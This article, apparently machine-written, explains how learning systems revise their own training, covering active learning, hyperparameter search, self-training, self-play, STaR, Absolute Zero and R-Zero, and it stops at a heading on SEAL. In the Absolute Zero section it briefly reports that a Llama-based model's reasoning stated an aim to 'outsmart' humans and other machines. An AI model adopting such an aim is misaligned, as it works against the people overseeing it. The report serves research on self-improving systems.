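# Systems that revise their own training or hypotheses: from active learning to automated model design

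## What a learning system changes and what it leaves fixed

A machine learning system works out a rule from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows a rule that somebody wrote. People collect the examples, decide what form the rule can take, choose the training settings and judge the result. For decades, researchers have been handing these jobs to programs. Some programs choose which examples a person should label, and others search for a neural network design. More recently, agents built on large language models (networks trained to predict text) have begun to rewrite training code, and in a few cases their own code.

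AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is an early example. A second program adjusted the settings of AlphaGo's move search. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) reports that this raised AlphaGo's win rate from 50% to 66.5% against a version with fixed baseline settings. AlphaGo improved itself only if the two programs count as a single system.

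A program that picks its own training examples or network design already alters its own learning, but whether this makes it a small version of a system that revises its own ideas is an open question. The answer matters for rules that single out self-improving AI and for forecasts that descend from I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines designing better machines. People who build research agents also debate the question. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), for example, starts from the worry that agents that only adjust numerical settings inside a fixed design offer little beyond older search tools.

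### The parts, in one small example

Suppose a chemist has 1,000 compounds, numbered from 1 to 1,000 in order of how readily they dissolve in fat. A program must predict which of them are toxic. The laboratory can test any compound for toxicity, but each test costs money. The program can consider only rules of the form "toxic above x", meaning that every compound numbered above x is toxic and the rest are safe.

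Toxicologists have proposed similar rules. *Computational analysis of calculated physicochemical and ADMET properties of protein-protein interaction inhibitors* describes one from a study of 245 compounds at the drug company Pfizer. The rule set cut-offs for fat solubility and polar surface area (roughly, how much of a molecule's surface carries uneven electric charge). Compounds with high fat solubility and low polar surface area were six times more likely to show an adverse event in rats or dogs than compounds with the opposite profile. Later analyses did not confirm the rule, possibly because they used different sets of compounds.

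A *hypothesis* is one candidate rule, such as "toxic above 620". The *hypothesis class* is the set of all rules the learner can choose from. For a measurement scaled from 0 to 1, *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) writes the class of cut-offs as the functions f_θ(x) = 1[x > θ], where θ is the cut-off. The function equals 1 when x > θ and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 ranked compounds, the class contains 1,001 different rules, including the one that labels every compound safe. *Activized Learning* (2011) treats cut-offs as perhaps the most classic example in research on learners that choose their own data.

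The program needs a restricted set of rules to predict anything about compounds it hasn't tested. There are 2^1000 ways to divide 1,000 compounds into toxic and safe. If the program considered them all, ten test results would leave 2^990, and for any untested compound exactly half of those would predict "toxic", so the program would learn nothing about the other 990 compounds. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* gives the general form of this argument and concludes that learning needs a *bias*, some reason besides the data for preferring certain rules. Restricting the program to a hypothesis class is a strong form of bias.

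Baxter (2011) points out in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* that a learner restricted to a class of rules will fail if the class contains no good rule, however much data it receives. Baxter adds that choosing the class is often the hardest part of the problem, and that experts usually do it by hand.

The *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss counts mistakes, though a chemist might count a missed poison as ten mistakes. The *training algorithm* looks for a hypothesis with low loss on the labelled examples. If the hypotheses are 1,001 possible cut-offs, it could try them all. For a neural network, it makes many small adjustments to the *weights*, the internal numbers that determine the network's output.

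*Hyperparameters* are settings that someone fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of those adjustments. In the compound example, the number of times the laboratory repeats each test could be a hyperparameter. With money for 60 tests, it can test 60 compounds once each or 20 compounds three times each, trading coverage for reliability. Franceschi and colleagues write training as h = A(D, λ), where the training algorithm A takes data D and hyperparameters λ and returns a hypothesis h.

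Something must then score the result. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses *evaluator* for anything that produces a quality signal for a candidate, whether a proof checker, a software test suite, another model or a human rater. The paper's definition of self-improvement depends on the evaluator, since "better" always means better according to some evaluator.

In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the learner, the learning procedure and the improver, using the example of a robot arm that keeps missing a grasp. Adding a corrected grasp to the training data updates the *learner*. The rule that selects which failed grasps need correcting is part of the *learning procedure*, which covers how a system collects data, judges results and turns them into updates. Whatever changes that rule is the *improver*, which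 can be a person, a fixed search or a program that has learned from experience. In the compound example, the chemist is the improver when she decides to change how the program chooses its tests.

### Held-out data and nested loops

A learner can fit its examples closely and still predict badly on new ones, so practitioners divide their data into three sets. The algorithm learns from the training set. The developer compares settings on the *validation set*, which is kept out of training, and uses the *test set* only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen system will do on new examples.

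University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a course handout, motivates the last division with a researcher who has 100 test items, on which an existing method scores 68% and the researcher's own method 64%. The researcher may be tempted to change a setting and test again. But with so few items, luck alone typically moves a score near 64% by about five points. Suppose the researcher tries ten variants that are no better than the original, and their errors are independent. The best of the ten will then score about 71% on average, which makes it look better than the existing method. Real variants share many of their errors, which makes this effect smaller but does not remove it. Repeated use makes validation scores misleading in the same way, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists overfitting through repeated validation among the limits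 of automated tuning.

Automated tuning has two nested loops. The *inner loop* trains a system with given settings. The *outer loop* changes the settings, runs the inner loop again and compares the validation scores. It searches for the settings λ that minimise M(A(D, λ), V), where A(D, λ) is the system trained on data D with settings λ, V is the validation set and M measures error. The possible values of λ make up the *search space*.

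Franceschi and colleagues explain why the loops cannot merge into one. Many hyperparameters set the strength of a penalty on complicated models, and this penalty can only add to the training loss. A program that chose the weights and the penalty strength together to minimise training loss would therefore pick the weakest penalty available, whatever the data.

Autoresearch, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a recent version of this arrangement. Its inner loop trains a language model of about 50 million weights for five minutes. Its outer loop is an agent, a larger language model inside a *harness* of code, prompts, tools and memory. The agent edits the training code, reads the validation score and tries again. It may edit one file freely, but it may not edit the files that prepare the data and compute the score.

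*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) used this setup to compare two kinds of outer loop under the same evaluator and the same 24-hour budget. Some methods could change only 14 settings, within ranges the researchers chose, while one agent could freely rewrite the training code. The starting score was about 0.991 (bits needed per byte of unseen text, lower is better). The code-writing agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.9770, and a conventional search over the 14 settings reached 0.9768.

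This result from early-2026 models is effectively a tie, and it is weak evidence of what stronger agents would do with the same freedom. The setup is more informative than the score. The agent was rewriting the training code of a different, smaller model, and its own weights and harness did not change, even though rewriting code looks much closer to self-modification than adjusting 14 numbers does.

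### What a program could revise

The compound program could change at several points, and each change leaves something else in place.

| What changes | In the compound example | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Labels requested | The program picks which compound the laboratory tests next | The rule for picking, and the 1,001 cut-offs |
| Settings | It tries one, three or five repeats per test and keeps the best | The list of options and the validation score |
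| Class of rules | It also considers bands, "toxic between a and b" | The idea of a band, and the way of comparing classes |
| Measurement | It ranks the compounds by polar surface area instead | The stock of available measurements, unless it devises a new one |
| The revising program | It rewrites the code that decides when to make any of these changes | Perhaps only the evaluator |

Better-chosen tests and better settings can help the program find a good cut-off sooner or more reliably, but they don't allow it to choose a band. If the toxic compounds are those ranked between 300 and 450, every one of the 1,001 cut-offs misclassifies at least one compound. Allowing bands raises the number of possible rules to 500,501, which includes the correct rule but also many more wrong ones that the program could choose.

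Changing what a learner measures can matter even more. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases* gives the example of a learner that must work out which blocks are stable on a table. The blocks differ in size, colour and shape, but only shape affects stability, and the learner isn't told this. If its rules can mention only size and colour, it cannot express the right rule.

The designer decides how much of a learning system the search can change. Franceschi and colleagues discuss a program for classifying product reviews as positive or negative, whose developers let the search vary both how the program turned text into features and how it trained. Other developers had fixed the features in advance. When the search covered both, a simple linear model reached 91.56% accuracy, while the best neural network in the comparison reached 92.22%.

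### Three answers

*Automated tuning* is a fixed procedure searching over options that designers laid out. *Self-modification* is a system changing the program, weights or rules that produce its own later behaviour. These working definitions overlap, since a program that adjusts its own learning rate by a fixed recipe satisfies both. *Recursive self-improvement* requires improvement that also makes the system better at producing its next improvements, and formal tests for recursion are stricter still. *ReSI* (2026) adopts a similar three-way distinction from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

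On one view, all of these methods are early steps along a single continuum. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a progression from chatbots that wrote snippets of code, through agents that work alone for hours, to a possible future stage of "closing the loop", in which models build their successors. As part of its evidence, the essay cites a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make the training code for a small AI model run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the result shows rapid progress on one part of the continuum but provides little evidence about the final stage. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also presents automated search as a path toward continual self-improvement. It reports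 that language models searching over research ideas found a training recipe that raised accuracy from 48% to 69%.

Baxter gives a more abstract reason to doubt that there is a sharp line between tuning and self-revision. He argues that adjusting a learner's bias to suit a fixed set of problems is just ordinary learning in a richer class, where some of the adjustable parts are labelled "bias". A program that moves from cut-offs to bands could equally be one that had 500,501 rules all along and started with the simple ones. But if every revision is ordinary learning in a larger class, that could be a reason either to see tuning as closer to self-revision or to see self-revision as more tuning.

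A second answer is that the methods are useful but limited by whatever their designers fix. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) observes that automated research on machine learning has long meant searching a space that researchers specify. Much automated selection of training data also follows a predetermined rule that stays fixed throughout, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). Chen and colleagues build their survey around the distinction between "bounded self-refinement", which is improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended systems, which also change the criteria or machinery of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected fall in the bounded category. They acknowledge that their count cannot cover work that AI companies choose not to publish. The limit has a benefit too, because without a fixed evaluator no one could check that a change was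 an improvement.

People who give this answer can agree with Anthropic about nearly every existing system. They disagree with it about whether programs will take over the fixed components one by one, as they did labelling and tuning, or whether the methods work only because something outside the loop stays fixed.

The third answer is that tuning and self-revision differ in kind. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) distinguish solving problems within a given frame from changing the frame by creating new concepts, measurements or evaluators. They argue that current systems are good at solving problems within a frame but rarely try to change it, and that searching better within a frame does not create a new one. Luo and colleagues make a related point with their robot. Training the robot to grip better under a fixed penalty for slipping changes its behaviour, while revising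 the penalty changes how it learns, and more training under the fixed penalty does not revise the penalty.

Both works leave open the possibility of closing the gap. Luo and colleagues allow that a system built from any of the familiar methods might reach recursive self-improvement, and Cao and Yang grant that programs already invent reusable concepts within narrow formal languages. Cao and Yang also answer the argument that every new frame was already part of some larger space by asking what a system can find with a limited amount of search. For them, a new concept counts if its benefits across a family of problems outweigh the effort it requires and it brings some of those problems within reach for the first time. By that standard, a compound program that chose bands from a menu may have done something different from one that came up with the idea of a band, even if both ended with the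 same rule.

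## Active learning: choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person or a laboratory should label. This suits problems where examples are easy to collect but expensive to label. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of speech: hours of it are easy to record, but someone must then mark where each sound begins and ends. Similarly, a chemist with 1,000 compounds and money for 60 toxicity tests must choose which compounds to test.

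### The query loop

Most applications start from a *pool*, a fixed collection of unlabelled examples. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, describe the usual loop. People label a small random sample, and the program trains a model on it. The program uses the model to score every unlabelled example in the pool, and people label the examples with the highest scores. The program adds these to its training set, retrains the model, and scores the remaining examples. This repeats until the labelling budget runs out.

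Methods differ mainly in the score. *Uncertainty sampling* picks the example whose label the current model is least sure of. Its usual score is the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ_y P(y | x) log P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the model's probability that example x has label y. With two labels, the score is highest when the model gives each of them 50%.

*Query by committee* trains several models and picks the example on which they disagree most. Lowell and colleagues trained ten models, each on a different random resample of the labelled data, and scored disagreement as

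(1/C) Σ_c Σ_y P_c(y | x) log [P_c(y | x) / P_avg(y | x)],

where C is the number of models, P_c is the prediction of model c and P_avg is the committee's average prediction. The score is zero when all the models make the same prediction.

A third score measures *expected information gain*, an idea that *Targeted active learning for probabilistic models* (2022) traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) turned it into a method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). The score is

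H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ],

where D is the data so far, θ is one setting of the model's parameters, and E_θ averages over the settings that D leaves plausible. The score is high when the overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible setting gives a confident answer.

Suppose two compounds each have a predicted 50% chance of testing toxic. For the first, the laboratory test is no better than a coin flip, so every plausible model gives 50%. For the second, half of the plausible models give 100% and half give 0%. Uncertainty sampling rates the two compounds equally. BALD gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 1 bit, the most information a yes-or-no answer can provide. The committee formula behaves the same way, because it is algebraically the BALD score with C trained models in place of the full range of plausible ones.

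A later score, EPIG (expected predictive information gain), measures how much a label would reveal about the labels of randomly drawn test examples, rather than about the model's parameters. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) describes both BALD and EPIG. If the chemist will only use compounds 1 to 300, BALD is still highest for a first test near compound 500, while EPIG is highest for a lower-numbered compound.

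### Ten tests on the compounds

The *version space* is the set of hypotheses still consistent with the labels so far. The compound program starts with 1,001 cut-offs. Suppose the true rule is "toxic above 620" and the tests make no mistakes. The program tests compound 500, which is safe, leaving 501 cut-offs. It then tests compound 750, which is toxic, leaving 250, and compound 625, which is also toxic, leaving 125. Each test removes about half of the version space, so ten tests are enough to find any cut-off.

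This is binary search, and BALD leads to the same tests. If all 1,001 cut-offs are equally likely at the start, testing compound 500 gives almost 1 bit of information, while testing compound 10 gives about 0.08 bits. Ten randomly chosen tests would leave an average of about 180 compounds between the highest safe result and the lowest toxic one, and the cut-off could be anywhere among them.

Now suppose that only compounds 401 to 450 are toxic, but the program still considers only cut-offs. It tests compound 500, which is safe, and infers that everything below 500 is safe too. It then tests 750, 875, 938, 969, 985, 993, 997, 999 and 1,000, all of which are safe. The only rule left in the version space is "none toxic", which fits all ten results but misses all 50 toxic compounds.

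Ten random tests would have had about a 40% chance of including at least one toxic compound, and 60 random tests about a 96% chance. If a compound at 420 were toxic and one at 500 were safe, no cut-off could fit both results, so the chemist would know that the class of rules was wrong.

### How many labels selection can save

*Label complexity* is the number of labels a learner needs to reach a given error rate ε. To learn a cut-off from error-free labels, a learner needs about 1/ε labels if the examples are random, but about log₂(1/ε) if it chooses them by binary search. As Dasgupta points out, a problem that would take a million labels with random examples takes about 20 with chosen ones.

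This exponential saving depends on the class of rules and on which rule is true. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives bands as a case where the saving can vanish. If the examples fall into 1/ε non-overlapping bands and at most one of them is toxic, a safe result rules out only the band it falls in, so every strategy needs about 1/ε labels, as many as random sampling. Once a test hits the toxic band, though, binary search quickly finds both edges. A learner whose class already included bands would need about 20 random tests on average to hit compounds 401 to 450, and roughly a dozen more to find the band's edges.

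Steve Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient* puts a number on this difference. Take all the rules that differ from the best rule h* on at most a share r of the examples, and find the share of examples on which any of these rules disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the second share to r:

θ = sup_{r>0} P[DIS(B(h*, r))] / r.

B(h*, r) is the set of nearby rules, and DIS is the region where they disagree. Cut-offs within ten compounds of the true one disagree about 20 compounds, so θ is 2. For the band from 401 to 450, θ is about 20. A rule that marks only one compound outside the band as toxic, such as compound 17, is wrong about 51 compounds. All such rules lie within 5.1% of the truth, but together they disagree about the whole collection.

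The coefficient θ helps determine how many labels are needed by CAL, a simple 1994 strategy named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. CAL goes through the examples one at a time and requests a label only for those on which rules in the version space disagree. Dasgupta reports that when the labels are error-free and the class contains a perfect rule, CAL needs roughly θ·d·log(1/ε) labels, while random sampling needs about d/ε. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for these cut-offs and 2 for bands.

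Under the same assumptions, *Activized Learning* proves that any ordinary learning algorithm has an active version that eventually needs fewer labels, for every nontrivial true rule. This is consistent with the result about bands, because finding a particular band takes a fixed number of tests, however precisely the chemist then wants to know its edges. The savings appear as she demands more precision. But if she has only 60 tests, finding the band may use most of them.

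The pool can also limit the savings. A chemist who must choose compounds from the shelf has fewer options than one who can make new compounds to order. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, compares these two situations for rules that draw a flat boundary through a space of n measurements. Suppose that for every direction from the centre, examples turn up in that direction or its opposite, and that they don't concentrate on any flat surface through the centre. Then a learner restricted to a pool needs nearly as few labels as one that can invent its examples. Without either condition, the pool learner may need about 1/ε labels where the other needs log(1/ε). Even with both conditions, the pool may have to be enormous. For any pool size fixed in advance, Sharma constructs a distribution in three or more dimensions on which the savings disappear.

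### Noisy labels and imperfect classes

Binary search is fragile when tests can be wrong. If each toxicity test has a 5% chance of error, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten results is wrong, and a wrong result sends the search into a region that doesn't contain the cut-off. Testing each compound three times and taking the majority result lowers that chance to about 7%, but requires 30 tests.

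Repetition doesn't help if the class contains no perfect rule. Let ν be the error rate of the best rule in the class, whether the errors come from noisy labels or from a badly chosen class. According to Dasgupta, getting within ε of that rule takes at least about dν²/ε² labels for any active learner on the hardest problems, and dν/ε² for a learner with random examples. If ν is 5% and ε is 1%, these are 25d and 500d, leaving out constants. The ratio of the first to the second is ν, so active learning saves the most labels when the best rule makes few errors. If that rule is wrong 30% of the time, the saving is only about threefold.

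*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes such results as at best a constant-factor improvement over passive learning when there is noise. Until recently, even that improvement wasn't guaranteed, because the known bounds included an extra factor such as θ that could cancel it. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, removed the extra factor from the leading term and proved that every class of rules benefits from active learning. For the toxic band, however, the best cut-off is "none toxic", with an error rate of 5%, and the benefit to the chemist is reaching that answer with fewer labels.

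Active learning may also start saving labels only late in the process. Dasgupta describes a simulation with ten measurements per example, where the best rule had 5% error. Active learning had no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. After 50 labels, it reached an error rate that random sampling needed about 500 labels to match. The simulation used knowledge of the true rule, which a real learner would not have, so it estimates how well this kind of strategy could do under ideal conditions.

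### Correcting for a biased sample

As the learner picks its examples, its training set looks less and less like the pool. This is *sampling bias*, and it can mislead the learner even when a better rule is available to it. Dasgupta's example has four groups of points on a line, with 90% of the points in the two outer groups. A small random sample will probably come entirely from the outer groups, so the learner puts its first cut-off in the middle. It then keeps requesting labels near that cut-off and overlooks a small group to the left. However many labels it requests, it settles on a cut-off with 5% error when another has 2.5%.

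One remedy is to keep every rule consistent with the labels so far, as CAL does, instead of relying on the single best guess. In the four-group example, rules that disagree about the overlooked group would remain in the version space, so the learner would eventually request a label there.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, instead weight the labeled examples. As each example arrives, their program sets a probability p of requesting its label. If it requests the label, the example counts 1/p times in training, so an example with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times. On average, the weighted loss of any rule then equals its true loss over the whole population. They proved that if p never falls below some positive minimum, the learner converges to the best rule in its class.

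They also give a version without a fixed minimum, which sets p according to how much the remaining rules differ about the example. It drops a rule only when the rule's loss exceeds the lowest loss by a safety margin. For the 1,001 cut-offs and a 5% chance of failure, this margin is so wide that the program would have to label more than 200 compounds before it could drop any rule, well over the chemist's limit of 60.

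In practice, Beygelzimer and colleagues used looser approximations. Their program requested fewer than a third of 2,000 labels to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and it matched a learner that had all of them. On five other datasets, a variant requested between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than with all the labels, and on one dataset it was 3.1 points lower. Because the reported comparison was with a learner that had every label, it doesn't show whether a random subset of the same size would have done nearly as well.

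*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) states that weighting is harder to apply to pools than to streams of new examples, and reports doubts about its value for deep networks. According to *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022), a weighted sample still differs from a random one, even though it gives unbiased estimates.

Weighting also can't supply a rule that the class lacks. Suppose the compound program gives every compound at least a 10% chance of testing and goes through all 1,000 once. That minimum alone will require about 100 tests, and the program will almost certainly test at least one toxic compound. It will then weight the results correctly and, with enough data, still choose "none toxic". It will do so even if each missed toxic compound counts as ten mistakes, because "none toxic" then counts as 500 mistakes, while "toxic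 above 400" counts as 550 for wrongly labeling 550 safe compounds as toxic. The data would contain evidence against cut-offs, but the program has no step that uses it to check whether the class is adequate.

Dasgupta describes another scheme that chooses its queries using clusters, without a class of rules. It arranges the pool into a tree of nested clusters before it sees any labels, then tests random members of each cluster. When the results within a cluster are mixed, it moves down the tree to smaller clusters. It runs few further tests on clusters that look pure. The scheme could find the toxic band if the tree contained a cluster that roughly matched compounds 401 to 450. The tree largely replaces the hypothesis class used earlier, and it doesn't change in response to the labels.

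### Comparisons with random sampling

The theory compares learners under known conditions, but a practitioner has to choose a strategy before knowing whether it suits the problem. Lowell and colleagues tested how much this matters by running uncertainty sampling, query by committee and a form of BALD on four text-classification datasets with three kinds of model, averaging ten runs of each experiment. In 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, at least one strategy beat random sampling with the same number of examples. But the best strategy varied, and individual strategies beat random sampling in only 60.9% of cases.

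The results were worse when one model chose the data and another learned from it. An example that confuses one model may be of little use to another, and only 37.5% of these transfers beat random sampling. On movie reviews, with a fifth of the pool labelled, an LSTM, a type of neural network, reached 67.2% accuracy when trained on random examples, 67.0% on examples it had chosen itself, and 65.1% on examples chosen by a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. This is a practical problem because people often keep using labelled datasets after they have replaced the models they first built with them.

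Active learning did better at finding names of people, places and organisations in text, where it consistently beat random sampling even when a different model had chosen the data. These experiments used small, now outdated models. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) repeated the test with transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. It describes training one transformer on data chosen by another as generally reasonable, although on most datasets some transfers worked and others failed.

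### Selecting data for language models

A language model can do many classification tasks before anyone labels an example, so active learning can start without labelled data. Older strategies have a "cold-start" problem because they need a fair amount of labelled data before their scores are informative. *ActiveLLM* (Bayer, Lutz and Reuter, 2026) avoids this problem by having a large model such as GPT-4 or Llama 3 choose which texts people should label. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) presents an algorithm from Google for choosing a useful and varied subset of a huge dataset, with a mathematical guarantee on the subset's quality. *From Selection to Generation* (2025) surveys the use of language models in active learning, including models that write new examples instead of picking existing ones.

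*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, August 2025) reports that Google cut the training data for a classifier of unsafe ads from about 100,000 examples to under 500. First, a language model labels a large set of ads, for example as clickbait or harmless. The program then clusters the ads under each label separately. Where clusters with different labels overlap, it finds pairs of similar ads with different labels and sends them to human experts. Some of the expert labels are used to retrain the model and the rest to evaluate it, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

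Krause and Chang tested two small models from Google's Gemini family on an easier and a harder task. They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model | Task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion weights | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion weights | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
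| 3.25 billion weights | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion weights | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved substantially on both tasks, and the smaller model did about as well as before with far less data. The measured reduction in data was 220- to 400-fold. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no experimental results.

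Choosing the examples well was only one of several changes, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed to the gain. Crowd workers had labelled the large dataset, and their agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The experts agreed with each other at about 0.8, and Krause and Chang say they need labels of roughly that quality to beat crowd labels reliably. The share of unsafe ads also rose from about 5% to about 40%. The evaluation examples came from the same selection process as the new training data, which probably gave an advantage to the models trained on it. Krause and Chang report no run with a few hundred randomly chosen, expert-labelled ads, which would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of better labels. Their result is good evidence that a few hundred expert labels can replace 100,000 poor ones, but weaker evidence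 for active learning itself.

### What an active learner revises

An active learner revises its evidence and, as a result, its choice of hypothesis. Each new label can change the model, which then affects which label the program requests next. But Google's engineers decided that their program would cluster the ads, pair up similar ones and stop when progress stalled, and nothing in the loop changes those decisions. In the compound example, the class of cut-offs and the rule for picking tests are also fixed.

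The query rule can also keep the program from detecting that its class is wrong. CAL and binary search request a label only when rules in the version space disagree about it, so whatever the label is, at least one rule matches it and stays in the version space. The program can narrow its class down to a single bad rule without encountering a contradiction, as it did with the toxic band.

Random tests can expose the mistake, but they use up the labels that active learning is supposed to save. Lowell and colleagues found the same difficulty in checking whether a query strategy works, since the check needs a fairly large random sample. Only the chemist, as the improver, can decide to set aside some of her tests for randomly chosen compounds. If she set aside 30 of her 60, she would have about a 79% chance of testing at least one compound in the toxic band.

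## Training on tasks and data the system makes itself

An active learner picks from examples that already exist and asks someone to label them. In recent years, developers of language models have also let the model write its own examples, starting with the worked solutions it trains on and later including the problems themselves. One motive is the limited supply of human-written text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that leading models will have trained on all of the public supply by 2028. But unlike a laboratory result, a label that the program makes up may not bring in information from outside the program. These methods differ mainly in where they get information about which answers are right or wrong.

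### Labels from a teacher model

In self-training, the simplest method, a teacher model learns from a few labelled examples and then labels a large unlabelled pool, usually keeping only the labels it predicts with high confidence. Nothing outside the program checks these labels. A student model trains on the original examples and the newly labelled ones, then becomes the next teacher. The model's weights change each round, while the pool, the confidence threshold and the training algorithm stay fixed.

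Suppose the chemist has tested only compound 500, which is safe, and compound 750, which is toxic. The teacher picks the midpoint, "toxic above 625", and labels the other 998 compounds. The student fits all 1,000 labels with this rule, so its training loss is zero. But if the true cut-off is 700, 75 of those labels are wrong. A confidence filter wouldn't help, because the labels it would keep, those below 500 and above 750, already follow from the two tests.

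Self-training can help when similar examples tend to share a label, because the teacher can spread one label across a whole cluster. In a recent variant, the same model serves as both teacher and student, but the teacher also sees extra information, such as a reference solution. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing that information. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that the student may mostly pick up the teacher's shorter, more direct style.

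### Self-play

The rules of a game determine who won, so a program can generate its own examples and still have them scored reliably. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used feedback on its play as early as 1959. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the program's learning algorithm stayed fixed.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays both sides of a game this way. The network then trains to predict the moves that the search chose and the result of the game, which makes the next search stronger. This is *expert iteration*, in which a slow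 expert (here the search) produces examples for a fast apprentice (the network) to imitate. Training changes only the network's weights, not the rules, the search procedure or the network design.

### STaR and the answer key

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) applied a similar idea to written reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each of a set of problems with known answers. The program keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places STaR early in a line of work that leads to systems that write their own problems.

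STaR checks solutions against an answer key, so it keeps lucky guesses along with sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will get another 15% right by chance, so about 27% of the solutions STaR keeps will contain bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe a later method, ReST-MCTS*, that addresses this by scoring the intermediate steps as well. The basic recipe is also limited because problems the model never solves add nothing to its training data.

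### Absolute Zero: puzzles checked by running code

In a proposer–solver loop, the system writes the problems it learns to solve. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model in both roles on small programming puzzles. As proposer, the model writes a Python program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. As solver, the model must predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several inputs and outputs. The system then checks the answer using Python. The loop discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The loop started from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

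The proposer earns nothing for a puzzle that the solver always solves or never solves. Otherwise it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, so it earns 0.5 for a puzzle solved half the time and 0.9 for one solved a tenth of the time. Training updates one set of weights for both roles. The three kinds of puzzle, the reward formulas and Python stay fixed.

Zhao and colleagues started from a coding version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 billion weights. Absolute Zero raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, while the best rival trained from the same version on human-written problems scored 44.3. Among models that started from the general version of Qwen2.5, the best rival scored 48.6 and Absolute Zero scored 46.8. Training on self-made puzzles could therefore compete with training on thousands of human-written problems,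 but which did better depended on the starting model.

Most of the gain came from practising on puzzles that the model could already write, and little came from learning to propose better ones. The general version gained 7.0 points with the full method and 5.6 with the proposer left untrained. A version built on Meta's Llama occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" humans and other machines. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such loops still need human oversight.

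### R-Zero: questions checked by a vote

Python can't check the answer to a mathematics question written in ordinary prose. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without an outside checker. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label. The Challenger's reward for a question is

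r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

where p is the share of the Solver's answers that match the label, which serves as its success rate. The reward is 0 when p is 0, 1 when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 1. The reason for preferring the middle is that the training method compares the Solver's answers to the same question with one another. If they are all right or all wrong, they earn the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce.

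A penalty reduces the reward for questions that resemble others in the batch. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these questions to give the majority answer, and the next round begins. Each round changes both models' weights but leaves the voting rule, the reward and the filter fixed.

Because p measures agreement among the Solver's answers, a vague question that splits them evenly earns the full reward. Uncertainty sampling failed in the same way with the compound whose toxicity test was equally likely to come out positive or negative.

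Three rounds of R-Zero training raised the average score of a 4-billion-weight model from Alibaba's later Qwen3 family from 42.6 to 49.1 on seven mathematics tests. With an untrained Challenger, the average was 45.0. Absolute Zero scored 46.4 starting from the same model, but it practised on code, while R-Zero practised on mathematics.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own updates

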